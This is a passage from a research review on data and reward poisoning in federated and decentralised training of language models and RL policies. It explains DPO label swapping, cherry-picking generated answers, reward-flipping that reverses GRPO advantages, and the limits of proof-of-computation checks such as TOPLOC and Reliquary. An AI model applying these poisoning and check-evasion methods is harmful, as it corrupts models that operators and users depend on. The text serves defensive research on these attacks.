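where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, with $\sigma$ now standing for the sigmoid function, so each pair pushes with a strength proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. This fades as the model learns the preference.

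A malicious client can swap the preferred and rejected answers in a comparison. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* explains that, in one mathematical version of DPO, each swapped label pushes training in a predictable direction. Let $m$ be the model's margin in favour of the honestly preferred answer. At $m=0$, a swapped pair affects training as strongly as an honest one. At $m=3$, the honest pair's strength has fallen to 0.05 and the swapped pair's has risen to 0.95. If a tenth of the votes on the same pair are swapped, their effects balance at $m=\ln 9$, about 2.2, so the model still favours the honestly preferred answer. But in a federation, a client may hold comparisons on prompts that nobody else has rated, so no honest vote directly opposes its swapped labels.

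### Swapped preferences in a federation

*FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with federated DPO. In each of 100 rounds, the server averaged updates from two of the ten clients. About 40 per cent of the 16,000 prompts were harmful, with the preferences favouring compliance. The harmful data included comparisons in which Zhu and colleagues had swapped the preferred and rejected answers. The clients in their scenario don't realise that their data is harmful, but a client that swapped its labels deliberately could send the same updates.

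The model complied with 30.8 per cent of a standard set of harmful requests after this training, up from 10.8 per cent before. On a separate set of unsafe prompts, compliance rose from 24 to 44 per cent. But the success rate of a fixed collection of role-play attacks fell from about 84 to 79 per cent. The model scored 33.9 per cent on a test of truthfulness, compared with 45.8 per cent after federated training on clean data.

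Zhu and colleagues' defence is a small classifier on each client's device that flags unsafe prompts and rewrites the comparison so that a refusal is the preferred answer. This reduced compliance with the standard harmful requests to 14.0 per cent, compared with 25.6 per cent when the flagged examples were deleted instead. Truthfulness rose to 38.9 per cent, recovering less than half of its loss. The defence protects against careless clients, but a malicious client controls its own device and can switch the classifier off.

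*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tests federations in which 1 to 20 per cent of clients are malicious. Clients use supervised instruction tuning, in which the model learns to copy example answers, and the attackers train their copies to refuse questions on chosen topics. The global model refused more often as the share of malicious clients increased. This attack is closer to label flipping than to reward poisoning, because the training examples contain the unwanted answer.

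### How much a false preference teaches

Experiments on centrally trained models disagree about how well a poisoned preference carries over to new prompts. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied a user who can only write prompts and vote on the model's replies. It found that a few hundred such interactions could teach a model false facts or insecure coding habits without noticeably lowering its general test scores. To find an upper limit, it also tested a model on 2,000 examples, 10 per cent of which were poisoned directly. The model then chose the false claim in 97 per cent of multiple-choice tests and repeated it in answer to 93 per cent of open questions.

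*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports weaker results with the same share of poisoned comparisons. Its models, trained with DPO on comparisons that favoured a negative view of AI, learned to rank those answers above the alternatives, but this preference only partly affected what they wrote on new prompts. One suggested explanation is that DPO trains only the relative preference. The margin $m$ can grow because the rejected answer becomes less likely, even if the preferred one remains improbable. The two works used different data and goals, so the share of poisoned comparisons alone does not reliably predict the damage.

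Theory gives a more pessimistic worst case. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies people who may misreport their preferences to steer the policy towards their own interests. It proves that, under one existing method, a single such person can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In the paper's example, this person disagrees strongly with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

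A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ people, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit in the worst case. The proof uses a classic theorem that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one fixed voter or choose between only two fixed options, and both can be very bad for the group.

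They get around this limit by adding assumptions and accepting approximate strategyproofness. Their method estimates each person's reward function and takes the median for each feature, so a person gains nothing by exaggerating beyond the median. Its policy approaches the best one as more people and comparisons are added, provided that rewards are linear in known features, the comparisons cover enough of the possible behaviour, and policies can adjust each feature independently. The last condition is hard for a language model to meet, because making an answer shorter usually also makes it less thorough.

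### What other participants can verify

Decentralised GRPO and federated human feedback differ in what the other clients can see. In GRPO, a client gains nothing by claiming that a wrong solution is correct, since everyone can recompute the score. The attacker has to exploit something the score doesn't measure, and the other clients can limit this by adding a length limit or a judge.

When preferences are kept private, the other participants see only an update. Publishing the comparisons would let them read both answers and the choice, but they still could not tell whether the choice was sincere. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024) warns that malicious actors could create fake accounts to fill a dataset with preferences that serve their own ends. An outside standard can settle some cases, as Zhu and colleagues' safety classifier does for harmful requests. It is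 much less useful for taste or political opinion, where the training is meant to collect people's differing views.

Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026) say in *Vision Paper* that a community that distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who spreads medical misinformation could send indistinguishable updates, and that no existing method handles this. They suggest comparing updates with those of a few trusted clients, or testing proposed preferences on prompts where the safe answer is known. They concede that neither would solve the underlying problem, and their small experiments include no malicious clients.

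They also propose defining clients as honest if their preferences lie within a fixed distance of a shared starting point, and excluding the rest. An operator would then have to decide how far an honest community's preferences can be from that point before the system treats the community as an attacker.

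## Evidence from applications and deployed systems

In all the attacks described so far, researchers played the attacker and started with full control of the malicious clients. A real attacker has to gain that control first, and needs a working federation to attack.

### Three ways to reach a client's rewards

Ma and colleagues argue that attacks on data are more likely in practice than attacks on a client's actions because data is easier to reach. Their example is a purchased device whose sensors are deceived. Fang and colleagues say that attacks on environments and rewards are often impractical, but do not explain why. Each position is reasonable for a different kind of attacker.

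An outsider who deceives a sensor needs the least access. Someone could stick a second barcode on a parcel so that a delivery robot's scanner counts it twice. The robot's owner might never notice, and the same trick could work on many robots. But this attacker cannot choose the false rewards precisely, whereas Ma and colleagues' attack calculates them from the client's policy parameters and recorded trips. Their experiments therefore measure the damage from a much better equipped attacker than the one in their example. The random reward changes they tested for comparison, which are closer to crude tampering, did much less harm.

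The owner of a device has more time and can replay recorded signals to every sensor. If the manufacturer has locked the software, the owner still cannot read the policy, and the software can reject impossible values. An owner who breaks the lock can run Ma and colleagues' attack in full, but can also forge updates. Malware or a dishonest software supplier can do both as well. This supports Fang and colleagues' choice to study forged updates, the more powerful attack.

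The risk from sensors also depends on how the operator calculates the reward. If a robot earns its ten points only when the customer confirms the delivery, it earns nothing from the second barcode.

### Is federated reinforcement learning in use?

Fang and colleagues write that federated reinforcement learning "has been widely deployed in real-world systems" and cite one work each for robotics, driving and networks of connected devices. The robotics citation is a 2013 survey of reinforcement learning, published three years before McMahan and colleagues introduced the term "federated learning", so it cannot be evidence of a federated deployment.

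*Federated Transfer Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes a method in which cars train a policy together, partly in simulators, while most of the training data stays in each vehicle. In experiments on a real-life collision-avoidance steering task, the federated policy did better than policies trained locally. The stated purpose of the experiments was to evaluate whether the method is feasible, so the paper reports a prototype test rather than results from a product.

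The citation for connected devices is a 2020 paper on edge caching, which stores popular content close to its users. Ma and colleagues list the same three fields but claim only that the method is "practically appealing" for them, which is the safer description. Companies may run systems they have not described publicly, but the robotics and driving citations do not show any.

Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues found that 12 of 16 surveys on the security and privacy of federated learning omit practical matters such as software frameworks and real-world applications.

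Supervised federated learning has a much clearer record of deployment. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) cite its use in Google's Gboard keyboard for next-word prediction, in Apple's Siri for speech recognition, and at the Chinese bank WeBank for credit risk prediction. They report that all federated applications in use at the time combined updates by plain averaging.

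### Poisoning at the scale of a phone keyboard

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that research on poisoning had assumed unrealistic attackers, who typically controlled 20 to 50 per cent of the clients. Gboard had about a billion installations, so a quarter of its clients would be 250 million phones. Drawing on earlier surveys and discussions with specialists, Shejwalkar's group put the realistic limit at 0.1 per cent of clients for an attacker who falsifies data and 0.01 per cent for one who forges updates.

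The second limit is lower because forging requires breaking into each device. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a phone costs about $25 to buy, not counting the work of unlocking it, hiding from security software and keeping up with changes to the app. At that price, 0.01 per cent of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. They add that someone who controlled that many phones could make money more directly, such as by bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer could reach a far larger share of phones, but would probably control the server too, and no aggregation rule protects against someone who controls the server.

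They then tested attacks at these shares on three classification tasks, with the server using plain averaging. The table gives the global model's accuracy in per cent.

| Task | No attack | 0.1% of clients falsify data | 0.01% of clients forge updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

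Falsified data lowered accuracy by at most two points, while forged updates lowered it by up to ten, even though a tenth as many clients sent them. With robust aggregation, neither attack lowered accuracy by more than 1 per cent in most settings, even when 1 per cent of clients were malicious.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also considered federations of up to 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals. They found data poisoning completely ineffective in this setting, even against plain averaging. They also did not consider forged updates a major risk, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software.

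### Which of these reasons apply to policies

Controlling a large share of the devices would be just as hard when a policy is trained on a million phones. Yet most experiments on federated reinforcement learning assume the attacker controls between a tenth and a third of the clients. Ma and colleagues' attack on CartPole succeeded with a budget of 1 when one in four clients was malicious. By their first-order estimate, if only one client in 1,000 were malicious, it would need a budget of 250 for the same effect. In a 300-step episode, that would change the total reward from 300 to about −4,000, a value that honest client software could easily reject.

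Small federations lack this protection. If five firms share a driving policy, one tampered fleet is 20 per cent of the clients. Contracts would discourage firms from cheating, and professional maintenance would make their software harder to break into, but neither would stop an outsider from manipulating rewards with a barcode.

The finding that false data is harmless when the clients are organisations is also less reassuring for reinforcement learning policies. Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend limiting how much data each client contributes, which works because an attacker needs many false labels. But an attacker can make a single false reward as large as they like, so limiting the number of trips would not be enough. The operator would also have to limit the size of each reward, in software that the attacker does not control.

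Norm bounding, another of the cheap defences they recommend, works on the server. It shrinks any update longer than a fixed limit down to that limit. In the two-action task with ten clients, suppose the limit is 0.25, the length of an honest update at $p=0.5$. One malicious client can then send at most −0.25, however large its false rewards are. The nine honest clients outweigh it as long as

$$9\,p(1-p)>0.25$$

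which holds for $p$ between about 0.03 and 0.97. Training from $p=0.5$ therefore stalls at 0.97 instead of approaching 1, which is a small loss. But if $p$ ever falls below 0.03, the honest updates are so weak that the malicious client can push it down further.

A large federation picks only some of its clients for each round, so malicious clients may take part infrequently. With 50 clients a round and 0.1 per cent of them malicious, an attacker takes part in about one round in 20. That gap is long enough to repair the classifier in the earlier comparison, which took six rounds, but not the policy, which took about 110. To do that much damage to the policy in one round, an attacker would need very large false rewards, and norm bounding would prevent this.

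When a policy learns from its own actions, an attacker who only falsifies data can still learn about the training. A robot has to drive under the current global policy to collect its trips, so anyone who watches it can see how that policy behaves and adjust the tampering accordingly. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that such an attacker learns nothing about the training, but this assumption fails here because it relies on phones using a different model from the one in training.

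### Open networks that train language models

Several live networks train language models by reinforcement learning on machines that belong to strangers. These networks are the closest thing to field evidence, but some differ from federated reinforcement learning in an important way: clients write answers and send them to a trusted trainer, which computes the updates. The clients' experience is therefore not private, and the operator can check it.

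In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model on maths and programming problems, with answers written on machines that anyone could contribute. Over two weeks, these machines did most of the computation, since writing the answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them.

Each answer came with a proof of computation, produced by the method in *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). Just before a language model chooses a token, it produces a long list of internal numbers. After every 32 tokens, the client records a compressed, 258-byte summary of the largest of these. A validator then runs the finished text through the same model in a single pass, which can be up to 100 times faster than generating it, and compares the numbers, allowing small differences because processors round differently.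 In tests on three models, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

A valid proof shows that the stated model processed the text. It does not show that the model chose the text, because any text produces valid numbers when a client runs it through the right model. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore added other checks:

- The network assigns each client its prompts, so that it cannot pick easy ones.
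- An answer must reach the maximum length or end with a stop token to which the model gave a probability above 0.1.
- The model must find the chosen tokens about as likely as it would find its own. Text from a weaker model contains too many improbable ones.

A client that fails a check forfeits a deposit and loses its place in the network. However, a client can still pass the checks while choosing which answers to submit. If the model shows an unwanted habit in one answer out of 20, a client can generate about 20 answers and submit one that shows it. The model generated that answer, so the proof is valid and the tokens look normal.

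The rewards are a more direct weakness. In INTELLECT-2, the clients' machines ran the programs that the model wrote and reported rewards with the answers. The checks that Jaghouar and colleagues list require a reported reward to lie within set bounds, but do not include grading the answer again. A client could report a wrong answer as correct and stay within those bounds. If it graded a whole group and swapped every 0 and 1, the group's mean would change from $\mu$ to $1-\mu$ while its standard deviation stayed the same. Every GRPO advantage would then change sign:

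$$\frac{(1-r_i)-(1-\mu)}{\sigma}=-\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The false group would push the model away from correct answers exactly as hard as honest grading would have pushed it towards them. The bounds prevent such clients from exaggerating, so they would need to write about half of the groups to cancel learning.

### When the client supplies the answer key

The company Gensyn runs RL Swarm, which has no central trainer. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) reports that thousands of community members ran it on their own hardware. Each client trains its own model on a mix of its own answers and other clients' answers. As in decentralised GRPO, each client scores all these answers itself, so false scores from others have no effect.

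However, clients also send the questions, the answer keys and instructions for checking answers. A receiving client that relies on a false answer key will compute false rewards even if its own software works correctly. It could work out the right answer to an arithmetic question independently, but for harder problems it may have nothing else to compare with. Amico and colleagues' algorithm does not require proof that a model wrote an answer, and they note that people could also contribute answers.

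Controlled experiments by Amico and colleagues, with eight small models and no malicious clients, show how strongly shared answers influence training. When half of the training examples came from other clients, the total reward was 94 per cent higher than without sharing. When three quarters did, the gain fell to 68 per cent and performance fluctuated. The researchers suggest that answers from weaker models held back the stronger ones. If honest mistakes can spread this way, deliberately bad answers probably can too, though the experiments did not test that.

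### A suspicious client on a live network

*Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) describes a network called Reliquary that closes some of these gaps. Its coordinator computes every reward itself. It also fixes in advance the random numbers that a model uses to choose tokens, so a client running the right model should choose nearly the same tokens as the trainer would. A client that dislikes an answer cannot draw another and can only withhold the whole group of answers, which loses it the payment.

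The trainer measures how often the client's token matches its own choice, counting only positions where the model was uncertain, and rejects answers that match less than 90 per cent of the time. Where the tokens differ, the trainer trains the model on its own choice. If a client inserts an irrelevant phrase, the phrase stays in the text as context, but the model does not learn to write it. This should weaken the phrase attack that Blagoev and colleagues demonstrated. Fanucci and El Hassani concede that a forger who stays within the limits may go undetected.

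Fanucci and El Hassani report on 11 days of training in October and November 2026, with 161 client accounts. Early in the run, one client sent answers that matched as little as 58 per cent of the time, and the network rejected eight groups of answers. They call the client "broken or forging" and do not establish which. An accidental fault is quite possible, since a bug in an early version of their own software had made clients use the wrong random numbers in 47.5 per cent of honest answers on one type of graphics card.

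In another 70 groups, the coordinator replaced suspicious tokens with the trainer's own choices, graded the answers again and got a different reward. It withheld payment for these groups, but the model had already trained on them. They made up less than 0.1 per cent of the roughly 81,000 groups in the run. A changed reward does not prove cheating, because an older copy of the model can also choose tokens that differ from the trainer's.

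The network's payments give clients an incentive to run lower-quality models. Fanucci and El Hassani calculate that without a minimum match rate, a client with a heavily compressed model would be paid for 59 per cent more tokens per second on one common card. Refusing to pay for bad answers removes that incentive, but it would not deter someone who wants to damage the model and can afford to lose the money.

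### Why a lack of reports proves little

Reliquary's operators could describe a suspicious client because they had its answers. In ordinary federated reinforcement learning, the server has no comparable data to inspect. Even if the operator obtained the client's records, it might not be able to tell whether a false reward came from a tampered scanner or a faulty one.

The damage may also go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose model reaches 78 to 82 per cent accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85, because it has no reliable benchmark for its own application. A delivery firm would likewise struggle to notice that its policy made every trip a minute longer.

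Operators who find an attack have little commercial reason to publish it. If five attacks had happened and each had a 2 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance that none became public would be about 90 per cent. Reports would also be lacking if hardly anyone had deployed a federated reinforcement learning system, in which case the lack of reports would not be evidence of how easily an attacker could poison one.
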